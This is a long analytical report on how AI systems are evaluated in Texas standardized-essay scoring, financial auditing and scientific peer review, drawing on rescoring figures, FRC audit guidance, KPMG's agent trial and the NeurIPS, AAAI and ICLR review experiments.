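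The share of written answers on the English II exam that got a zero then rose from about a quarter in the spring round, which people had scored, to about 8 in 10 in the autumn round, according to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article from the teachers' union Texas AFT.

The agency gave two explanations. Most students who take STAAR in December are retaking it after a low score, so they are weaker writers than the spring group. The scoring rules had also changed. In December 2022 only a blank answer could get a zero, but after the redesign an answer with no coherent structure or evidence could get one too.

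Because of the retakes, the union's comparison can't show much about the engine. But retakes don't explain the "drastic increase" in zeros that the superintendent also reported in Lewisville, a district where some students take the test for the first time in December. The new scoring rules might explain it. The superintendent said she couldn't tell whether the engine or the test question caused the increase.

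In the agency's random sample for spring 2024, people scored the same essays as the engine without seeing its scores, which makes the comparison fair. People gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did on all eight essay questions. On the fifth-grade question, people gave a zero to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. So by spring the engine was no harsher than people at the bottom of the scale. But Cambium had refitted it by then, and the sample excludes essays that got a zero from a fixed rule, so the December zeros remain partly unexplained.

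### Paid and free rescoring

A district that doubts a score, or a parent acting through the district, can have a person rescore the answer. The district pays a $50 fee only if the score does not improve. Officials told the San Antonio Report that the fee predates the scoring engine. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the agency does not allow a review to lower a score.

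Since December 2025 the state has also rescored some essays automatically and for free. The Texas Education Agency (2026) says that a person rescores the essay if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring only from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), Northside, a San Antonio district, reports that automatic rescoring affected 23% of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

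The agency didn't specify in its announcement whether an automatic rescore can lower a score. But the rule covers only students just below a cut-off. It can correct a mistaken fail, but not the result of a student who landed just above the cut-off because an essay was scored too generously.

### What 64,489 requests can show

KSAT reports the number of requests to rescore reading tests each spring, and the Longview News-Journal gives the 2025 results as of that July.

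| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

The 2024 figure looks odd, because Dallas alone says it requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year. Dallas may have counted other subjects, or counted answers while the state counted tests. Either way, the jump between 2024 and 2025 may be smaller than it seems.

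Requests tripled in 2026, but the share that succeeded fell, as one would expect if districts submitted their most promising cases first and then moved on to weaker ones. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth to superintendents and the media talking about rescoring. Free rescoring also contributed: some districts said it freed up money for more requests, and one said it had submitted the tests of students two points from the next level because the state was already covering those one point away. The number of requests therefore depends heavily on what districts know and can afford, so it is a poor guide to whether the engine got worse.

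The 13,300 raised scores almost certainly exclude automatic rescores. KSAT doesn't say so explicitly, but it mentions the figure directly after the requests and says that corrections doubled from the previous year, when automatic rescoring didn't yet exist. If automatic rescoring covered 23% of tests statewide, as it did in Northside, it affected more than 700,000 of the 3.2 million students. If the 13,300 included those rescores, fewer than 2% of rescored tests would have received higher scores, which is far too few given how often two human raters disagree.

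Two other statistics are less informative than they sound. Nearly 90% of the districts and charter networks that requested rescoring saw at least one score go up. But if one test in five goes up, a district that submits ten tests has an 89% chance of at least one increase. Fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed, which is hardly reassuring because nobody had rescored most of the others.

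Computers had set 58% of the scores that went up in 2026, and people had set 42%. But people set only about 28% of all scores in 2024. If that share was the same in 2026, a score set by a person was nearly twice as likely to go up as one set by a computer.

That doesn't show that people are worse at scoring, because people get the hard essays, on which a second person is more likely to disagree with the first. Districts also choose which tests to send in, and they may choose differently for engine-scored and human-scored tests. A fair comparison would need the number of requests for each kind of score and essays of similar difficulty.

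### How chance raises scores

Some scores would go up even if every scorer were unbiased. Suppose each essay has a correct score, and any scorer, human or machine, gives that score half the time, one point too few a quarter of the time and one point too many a quarter of the time. A second scoring then comes out higher than the first with probability:

(1/4 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/16, or about 31%

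The first term covers essays initially scored one point too low, and the second covers essays initially scored correctly. The second scoring also comes out lower 31% of the time, but those cases count as unchanged because a review can't lower a score. The state would report that it had corrected 31% of the scores it reviewed, and the average score would be about 0.4 points too high.

The noise in this example is invented, but the result is close to the 28% of requests that succeeded across Texas in 2025. Either a fair engine or a harsh one could produce a rate like that, because the rate also depends on how noisy the scoring is and how well districts pick their cases. A Texas court made a similar point in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued the state partly over automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person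 agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary scoring disagreement. If two unbiased scorers are equally noisy and the essays are picked at random, the second score can't be higher more than half the time. But scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas districts submitted for rescoring, and on 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. Districts can push the rate above half by choosing tests carefully, but scores rose on only about 30% of the other tests Dallas submitted that year. In nearly 40% of the Dallas third-grade cases, the score rose by four points or more on a 10-point scale, far more than ordinary disagreement would usually produce. Something probably went wrong, but these figures don't show whether the fault lay with the engine, the people who gave some of the first scores, or the people who rescored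 the tests.

Results in 2026 were also uneven. In the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district near San Antonio, scores changed on 29% of the reading tests it submitted for grades 3 to 8, but on only 8% of its high-school English tests.

### What a random sample would reveal

A better test of the engine is to pick finished scores at random, have two people score each answer independently without seeing the engine's score, and count how often the human scores are higher or lower than the engine's. Comparing the two human scores shows how much people disagree, so the state can estimate how much of the gap between engine and human scores comes from the engine. The sample also reveals scores that are too high, which districts are unlikely to pay $50 to challenge.

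Texas already collects most of this information. Two people score every essay in its random sample, and in spring 2024 the engine's average score for ideas was slightly higher than theirs on seven of the eight essay questions. If the state had rescored every essay that spring and let scores fall as well as rise, the average score for ideas would probably have gone down a little. Rescores requested by districts could not have shown this. The same comparison for the third-grade essay of spring 2025 would resolve much of the uncertainty about what happened with that essay.

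A systematic search can also find mistakes the engine didn't make. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on questions the engine doesn't score, which ask for a number, word or phrase. In the state's annual review, content experts had looked at answers that didn't fit the original rules. They might, for example, decide to accept "ferst" for "first". The review raised scores for about twice as many students as the districts' 64,489 requests did.

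### Massachusetts and New Jersey

*New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, in Government Technology, reports that AI grading errors were blamed for 1,400 incorrect scores on the 2025 Massachusetts state tests. This figure counts only the errors that were discovered, so it doesn't give the engine's overall error rate. It also can't be compared with the 13,300 scores that Texas raised, because many of those changes may reflect ordinary differences of opinion between two scorers.

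Around 2016, New Jersey had one person and one engine score each piece of student writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. This design can catch errors the engine makes with high confidence, but it requires a person to read every essay. The state gradually moved away from it, and by 2025 an automated system alone scored about 90% of essays.

In spring 2026 New Jersey introduced new tests, with Cambium in charge of scoring. The company planned to train its engine on human scores from the previous autumn's practice tests and to send "unusual" or "borderline" answers to people. Its proposal assumed that people would score 25% of all answers. That was a larger share than the year before, although news coverage presented the change as a move to AI.

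Steve Beatty, the president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to check the writing of every student who fails an AI-scored section. That would catch errors that caused a student to fail, including those made with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would miss. Students who passed because the engine scored their writing too high would still pass.

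## How AI is used to audit financial statements

Audit firms are bringing AI into every stage of their work, even though its results are harder to check than automated essay scores. A state that doubts its scoring engine can have two people reread a random sample of essays. This doesn't work as well for audits because serious errors in company accounts are rare, so a small random sample usually contains none, and the people responsible may have hidden them.

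### What an auditor promises

A company's directors draw up its annual accounts, an audit firm checks them, and investors and lenders rely on the firm's opinion. The opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but it doesn't guarantee that every figure is right.

A misstatement is material if it could sway the decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors set a threshold early on, often with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, which is £2 million for a company that earned £40 million. They then plan their tests around a lower figure, say £1.5 million, because several small undetected errors can add up to a material one. Some misstatements are material at any size, such as a hidden payment to a director.

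Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence, but not certainty. Auditors think about the remaining risk of a false pass with a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. Suppose an auditor wants to keep audit risk at 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 40% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be as high as 25%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the company's checks don't work at all, control risk rises to 100% and the auditor must test enough to lower detection risk to 12.5%.

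Auditors rarely put exact numbers into this formula, but it explains why they may accept an imperfect tool. According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, a firm may tolerate a higher risk of mistakes in a tool's output if audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. For example, a program that reads every invoice but misreads one in fifty could leave less risk than a careful person who reads 60.

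### What machines do at each stage

An audit begins with risk assessment, in which the auditor works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. An LLM can do some of the extensive reading this requires. In one of the FRC's hypothetical examples, software splits a year of board minutes into numbered passages. An LLM then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and merges the results, citing a passage for every point. The firm in the example still requires the auditor to read the minutes, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough to replace that reading. The tool therefore helps the auditor decide what to focus on more than it reduces the reading.

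The auditor then tests the company's controls, such as a rule that two managers must approve every payment above £10,000. An ordinary rules-based program can list the payments that break this rule. LLMs are more useful for judging whether a control would work as described. In an FRC example of what can go wrong, a tool compares each control with a set of criteria and combines the verdicts into an overall rating, but has not been prompted to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The rating may therefore be too generous. If one employee could switch off both the approval rule and the alert that reports breaches of it, each control might still pass on its own.

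Next come the transactions. To vouch an expense, an auditor starts from an entry in the company's books and finds the document that supports it. Traditionally a junior does this for a sample. Document-extraction software reads the supplier, date and amount from a scanned invoice, compares them with the books and passes mismatches to a person. In an April 2025 press release, KPMG (2025) announced agents for vouching expenses, with others for testing controls to follow within a year. (The match is only as good as the invoice, which a client can forge.)

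Some of the largest figures in a set of accounts are estimates that can't be checked against an invoice. If a company bought a rival for £200 million, the auditor must judge whether the rival is still worth that much, which depends on forecasts of sales and interest rates. An LLM can compare this year's forecast with earlier ones, suggest questions for management or draft a memo, but the auditor has to decide whether management's answers are convincing.

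Finally, the partner in charge compares the company's uncorrected errors with the materiality figure. The partner can give a clean opinion, give a qualified one, declare the accounts wrong as a whole, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Software can also help with the paperwork at this stage, though a person still signs the opinion and is responsible for it. KPMG's 2025 release included an AI tool for disclosure checklists, which list what accounting rules require a company to publish.

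The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that AI-based scoring of transactions and automated matching of evidence are increasingly common in the audits the regulator inspects. The regulator saw only limited use of generative AI.

### A million entries, 100 of them false

A journal entry records a transaction in a company's books, including the accounts affected, the amount, the date and the person who entered it. Managers can inflate profits with false journal entries, so auditors look for suspicious ones. Older tools apply fixed rules, such as flagging entries made at weekends or just before the year end.

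An anomaly detector is a machine-learning model that scores every entry for how unusual it is. It learns which combinations of accounts, amounts, times and users are normal in the ledger. It gives a high score to a sale that increases the value of a warehouse, because sales normally increase the amount customers owe. It usually can't learn from labelled examples, as a scoring engine does, because few companies have thousands of entries that someone has already labelled true or false.

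Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false entries and 0.5% of the genuine ones.

| | False entries | Genuine entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.8% of the flags (about one in 57) point to a false entry. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the audit team needs about 850 hours to check them all. There are so many genuine entries that the detector flags far more of them than false entries, even with a tiny error rate.

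The detector is still far better than chance. A random sample of 60 flagged entries has about a 66% chance of containing a false one, compared with about 0.6% for a random sample of 60 entries from the whole ledger.

The team could also make the detector stricter about what it flags. Suppose it catches only 60 of the false entries but wrongly flags only 0.05% of the genuine ones. It then produces about 560 flags, which take 93 hours to investigate. About 11% of the flagged entries are false, but 40 false entries get through instead of 10. Materiality helps with this choice because the team can start with the largest amounts, but someone who knows that can split a large false entry into many small ones.

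The 90% is the hardest number to measure, because the firm would need to know about every false entry in a real ledger, including those nobody has found. It can plant fake entries and count how many the detector flags, but it can only plant the kinds of fraud it has thought of. A manager who knows the business can also make a false entry look normal. Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics told Raconteur it was unclear whether anyone could ever prove that an AI tool detects everything regulators expect auditors to find.

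Scoring an entry is also a weaker test than vouching it, which gives the auditor documents for each expense checked. Scores show only which entries look odd, and a low score is no evidence that the goods arrived. The FRC accepts that whole-population tests may be less conclusive about each item, as long as a firm doesn't overstate what they prove.

### Transactions that never reached the books

An audit firm that tests every entry in a company's books can still miss costs the company hasn't recorded. Suppose a supplier sends a £3 million bill in December and the finance director doesn't record it until February. The company's reported profit is £3 million too high, which is more than the materiality figure of £2 million in the earlier example. Every entry in the books is genuine, so even a perfect anomaly detector would find nothing wrong.

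To find the bill, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, from outside evidence to the books. Payments in January and February may settle bills that belonged to the previous year. Delivery records may show goods the company hasn't paid for, and suppliers and banks can confirm what it owes them. Software can do much of this matching. One of KPMG's agents from 2025 searches for unrecorded liabilities, and a pattern-finding program might detect that the monthly electricity bill is missing for December.

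AI can only review evidence that the auditor thinks to ask for and can get. If a company secretly borrows from a bank it never mentioned to the auditor, the loan leaves no gap in a regular pattern for AI to detect. The loan may not appear in any file the company hands over, in which case reading those files faster won't reveal it.

### More than 100 agents on one audit

For most of these tasks, people have moved the results from one tool to the next. In 2026 KPMG tried using AI agents for the whole sequence in an experiment called Project Exponential. The firm used more than 100 agents to review the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized firms on the London stock market, while its accountants carried out the real audit. The Irish Times, which published the Financial Times report of the experiment, describes it as the first use of AI across all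 phases of a large UK audit.

A team built the agents in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. People set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the business and earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged the conclusions. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its formal opinion.

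Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said the AI had in some cases gone much deeper than the human team and asked "better questions". She also said a person had to intervene when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. It would be useful to know whether a routine check was bound to catch this failure or someone noticed it by luck, because if it was luck, the agents may have made similar mistakes that nobody saw.

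Neither the Financial Times report nor ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* gives an error rate for the agents or the accountants. KPMG had not answered ITPro's request for details by publication. The claim that AI asks better questions comes from a firm that hopes to sell AI-based audits, and it concerns a single company.

Parallel audits could produce much better evidence than this. Suppose the accountants find 10 misstatements and the agents find 12, with 8 on both lists. The agents found 80% of what the accountants found, so if the two teams searched independently, the agents' 12 are about 80% of all the misstatements. The total is then about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one remains undiscovered. But two teams that follow the same firm's methods probably tend to overlook the same misstatements, which would make the true number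 higher.

KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits, which is still a small number for measuring failures. Even if the agents missed nothing material in all 20, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14% per audit. The evidence will be weaker still if some of the accounts contain no material error, because those accounts don't test whether the agents would find one.

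Burnet said that few companies had data clean enough for agents to work with, and that the technology for running thousands of such audits was not yet available. She also said that KPMG's system records all of the agents' work, down to the individual characters they used in a document. A reviewer could in principle trace any conclusion to its source, although more than 100 agents will produce a lot of work to review.

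PwC's global assurance leader, Andy Hammond, says his firm has run several parallel audits, testing AI extensively without relying on it. EY says it has built agents into the platform its auditors use for 160,000 audits. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, EY expects the technology to support every audit activity from start to finish by 2028. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* reports that KPMG planned to pilot agents that choose and launch other agents, for auditing revenue and the value of equipment and warehouses.

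EY's figures measure how many audits the technology could reach, but they don't show how well it works. They also show how large the base-rate problem could be. The platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal data a year for 130,000 staff. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of those lines, it would produce about 7 billion false alarms a year, or about 54,000 per person. EY presumably sets its tools to flag far fewer lines, but then they are likely to miss more real problems.

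Announcements like EY's are hard to reconcile with the limited use of generative AI that the FRC's inspectors saw. Timing may partly explain the difference, since inspectors look at finished audits. Auditors may also have tools that they don't use.

AI agents that examine a company more closely could also weaken the auditor's independence. A system that reads everything a company produces will probably find ways to improve the business, and clients would pay to hear about them. But UK rules limit the advice auditors can give to companies they audit. The FRC has warned that passing on such insights could be a "distinct threat" to auditors' integrity and independence.

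### How a small mistake grows

The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. In the announcement, the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), it called this the first such guidance from any audit regulator and said it was not reacting to quality problems it had found. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three categories:

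- Deficient output: the tool gets something wrong. An LLM may invent a contract clause, leave one out or draw an illogical conclusion.
- Misuse of output: the tool is right, but the auditor misunderstands the result. For example, a tool finds and summarises any leases in a set of contracts. The auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations.
- Non-compliant methodology: the tool works and the auditor uses it as instructed, but the firm's instructions fall short of auditing standards. A firm might, for instance, let its auditors treat a low anomaly score as proof that an entry is genuine.

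A more accurate model reduces only the risk of deficient output. It may increase the risk of misuse if auditors start to trust the tool with questions it wasn't built to answer.

Deficient output can also come from how the parts of a system fit together. The FRC describes a hypothetical tool that chooses which sales contracts an auditor should test. Software divides the contracts into passages, and an LLM extracts content that may signal a risk, such as a bonus or a right to a refund. The LLM then evaluates anything that needs judgement. A calculator turns the results into a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. By default, nobody reviews the individual scores.

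Suppose the threshold is 10 points (the FRC gives no numbers) and a contract should score 12, with 7 for its length and 5 for a right to a refund. The contract lets the customer return the goods and recover the price, but it never uses the word "refund", and the LLM overlooks the passage. The evaluation step therefore never considers the refund right, the calculator correctly arrives at 7, and the contract is left out of the audit sample. If the company uses the same wording in 300 contracts, all 300 may be left out.

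The FRC calls it amplification when a minor error in one component becomes a serious one after others have processed it. Information can also become distorted even though each component does its job. A clause that allows refunds only for late delivery may become "refunds in some cases" in a summary, and then "refunds" in a summary of that. Two components may also interpret the same data differently. For example, the LLM may report a contract length of 3, meaning years, and the calculator may read it as months.

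An LLM agent coordinating a long job can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may repeatedly condense its original instructions. After enough rounds, it may be working toward a slightly different goal from the one the auditor set. Small errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time.

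The FRC suggests checking results early in the chain, removing unnecessary steps and applying fixed rules to what one component passes to the next. In the contract example, the LLM also refers a passage to a person when its confidence is low. This has the same weakness as the confidence rule in Texas, because the LLM won't refer a passage that it has missed or misread with high confidence. The FRC also suggests having a second LLM review the first one's work. That should catch some errors, but the LLMs that marked university essays for OpRaise agreed much more closely with one another than with lecturers, so a second LLM may miss the same errors as the first.

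### Whether audits are getting better

The FRC questioned the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) in 2024. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none had a formal process for measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. They could in principle compare the quality of audits that used a tool with the quality of those that didn't.

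The review covered automated tools in general, many of them conventional data analytics, though Raconteur presents the finding as one about AI. At the time, the six firms used generative AI only for aids such as chatbots. The firms did test their tools before releasing them and were looking to develop better monitoring. The FRC now plans to examine how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI in audits.

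For comparison, human-led audits often fall short. The FRC inspected 116 UK audits in 2025/26 and judged that 21% needed more than limited improvements, including three that needed significant improvements. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) counts the audits in which a firm did not gather enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives a combined rate of 8% for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives rates for a wider range of firms, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives rates for audits of brokerage firms.

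| Audits inspected | Share that fell short |
|---|---|
| UK, six largest firms, 2025/26 | 17% |
| UK, other firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers, 2025/26 | 54% |
| US, Big Four, 2025 | 8% |
| US, all inspected firms, 2024 | 39% |
| US, audits of brokerage firms, 2025 | 66% |

These rates don't show which country has better auditors, because the two regulators use different standards and don't choose audits purely at random. They also don't measure how often auditors pass accounts they should have failed. In its report on Deloitte, where 3 of 64 audits were deficient, PCAOB (2026) explains that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated. An auditor who skips a test may still reach the right opinion.

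In the United States, the Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, but without a comparison between audits that used AI and similar audits that didn't, the drop does not show whether AI improved audits. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the drop was random variation. A change in how the firms audit, how the PCAOB inspects or how strict it wants to be could each explain it. The rate had also more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from 12% to 26%.

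The inspections show where better tools would help most. In 2025/26 the FRC found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment (whether assets such as an acquired business are still worth their value in the books) and 24% of those that covered revenue. The most common problem with impairment was that auditors had not sufficiently evaluated or challenged management's assumptions. In their own investigations of past failures, firms blame habits such as relying too heavily on last year's work and seeking confirmation of what the team already believes.

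Matching invoices faster does little to solve these problems. A tool that reliably produced better questions about management's forecasts would help, so KPMG's claim is worth testing properly. Better data tools could also help somewhat, since journal entries were among the three areas with the most deficiencies in the US audits of brokers and dealers, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

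For a proper test, researchers could plant misstatements in realistic accounts, including a few unrecorded bills and some overoptimistic forecasts, then have teams audit them with and without the AI. Because the researchers would know what was wrong, they could count both misses and false alarms. The weakness would be realism, as with planted journal entries, and auditors who know they are in an experiment may be unusually suspicious.

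Restatements, in which companies correct figures they have already published, offer evidence of how well real audits catch errors. A material restatement after a clean opinion usually means the auditor approved accounts that were materially wrong. But a restatement may take years, and undiscovered fraud never leads to one. Audit firms that invest heavily in AI also tend to be large and to have different clients from other firms, so a lower restatement rate might have nothing to do with their software.

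Restatements are also rare, which makes improvements hard to detect. Suppose 3% of audited companies later restate their accounts, and an AI tool cuts this by a fifth, to 2.4%. Researchers would need about 11,400 audits with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

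## AI reviews of scientific papers

A scientific conference can test its reviewers by sending the same paper to two separate committees and comparing their decisions. The committees often disagree, so human decisions are an unreliable standard for judging an AI reviewer.

In peer review, researchers judge a paper by others in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. At a big AI conference, several reviewers each write a report and score the paper. The authors can usually reply, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair (a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) recommends whether to accept. Other scientists then treat the paper as vetted, and universities count it when they hire. Much of this work falls to junior researchers, and hardly any of them are paid, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

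### One paper, two committees

In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, duplicated a random 10% of its submissions and sent each copy to a different committee, without telling either. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcomes for 882 of these papers.

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
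|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepts** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee rejects** | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The table slightly overstates the committees' agreement, because 118 of the 580 joint rejections are papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27%.

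Many of these papers were close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions the area chair marked as borderline count as agreements. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

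The growth of NeurIPS doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement between its review committees. In an earlier experiment in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size, the committees also agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Two committees choosing papers at random would have agreed on 23.5%, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

An AI that copied one committee's decisions perfectly would therefore disagree with another committee on nearly a quarter of papers. Agreement with human verdicts, the usual test for an essay-scoring engine, can't show much about how well an AI reviews papers. There may not even be a single right verdict. When NeurIPS asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, they disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

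### How AAAI produced 22,977 reviews in a day

The AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its committee to 28,000 people. It also had OpenAI's GPT-5 write one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. All the reviews together took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

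Simply asking an LLM to review a paper tends to produce a poor review, so the organisers split the job into steps. Software first converted each paper into structured text, because in early tests the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. The LLM then went through the paper five times, each time with its earlier findings to hand:

| Stage | What the LLM examined | Extra tool |
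|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, data, measures and statistics | Running Python code |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Running Python code |
| Significance | Closely related work and how new the paper is | Web search |

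The system then drafted a review, checked the draft for claims the paper didn't support, and wrote a final version. The steps ran in a fixed order, but the model could decide when to run code or search, so the system fell between a plain LLM and an agent.

The organisers told the model to search only for work published at leading venues and to ignore preprints, the unreviewed papers that researchers post online. AI researchers share much of their newest work as preprints, so the system could judge an idea original when another group had already posted it.

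A smaller OpenAI model then checked every review for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The model wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. LLMs often invent citations, but in 100 randomly chosen reviews with 1,356 citations, the organisers found none to a paper that didn't exist and only one that gave the wrong venue.

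The AI reviews carried no score or recommendation. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* states that people make all the decisions and that authors can answer the AI review as they would a human one. But AAAI reviews papers in two phases, and authors could reply only if their paper reached the second. Senior members already had the AI review and at least two human reviews when they decided which papers to reject in the first phase. If the AI review of a rejected paper contained a mistake, the authors couldn't correct it before that decision.

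### What the people who read them thought

AAAI sent authors and committee members a voluntary questionnaire about each review, human or AI, and got 5,834 responses. Of these, 2,009 were about AI reviews. People rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* compares the average ratings on nine questions, and the AI reviews did better on six. These are the largest differences in each direction:

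| The review... | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| contained technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

People thought the AI reviews found more errors in papers but also made more errors themselves. 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% disagreed. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance badly. Others found its reviews too long.

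The overall differences are not quite a fair comparison, because authors sent in 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the published averages pool everyone. Authors may well judge any review more harshly than committee members do, since their own work is being criticised. If so, the pooling makes human reviews look worse. The preference for AI was stronger among authors than among committee members. The respondents were also volunteers, and the 575 responses from authors about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

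### Planting errors in published papers

The AAAI team tested how many errors its review system missed, since opinions about a review can't show this. The team took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had an LLM insert 783 weaknesses, one at a time, such as a missing comparison or a misread result. They ran the full system on each altered paper and, for comparison, asked an LLM for a review with a single instruction. Another LLM judged whether each review had pointed out the inserted weakness. People checked 40 of those judgements and rejected one.

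| Type of weakness | Caught with one instruction | Caught by full system | Sampled weaknesses that both human checkers thought worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| **All** | **43%** | **64%** | **22 of 35** |

Splitting the review into steps clearly helped, but it also lost some information. The significance stage alone caught 53% of the significance weaknesses, while the final review included only 45%. Details also disappear between summaries in the FRC's audit examples.

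The 64% is harder to interpret. Going by the last column, perhaps a third of the planted weaknesses were too trivial or too doubtful for a good reviewer to mention, so some of the misses may have been sensible. The benchmark didn't count false alarms, so a system that listed every conceivable fault would do well. OpenAI models both planted the weaknesses and looked for them, and related models may treat similar things as mistakes. No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught more or fewer.

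### Whether decisions get better

Every paper in the AAAI pilot got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews led the conference to accept better papers. Committee members said in only 14% of survey responses that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, and in 56% they said it hadn't. Nobody knows how many of the changes were for the better. A reviewer might have called an AI review useful even if it led them to reject a good paper.

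A conference could repeat the NeurIPS experiment and give AI reviews to half of the duplicated papers. If AI reviews cut disagreement between committees from 23% to 20%, the conference would need to duplicate about 5,900 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even then, the committees might agree more often simply because they had read the same AI review, whether or not it was right.

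*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. It tested a more modest use of AI, in which LLMs commented on human reviews instead of writing their own. About half of the 44,831 reviews submitted for ICLR 2025 were chosen at random. For each one, a chain of five LLM calls checked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and rude remarks, and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer.

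Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that got suggestions from an LLM, compared with 9% of those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, the reviewer pasted the LLM's two suggested questions into the review word for word.

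The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the number of papers, the result is consistent with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points. It is also weak evidence of the quality of the decisions, because a conference can accept better papers without accepting more of them.

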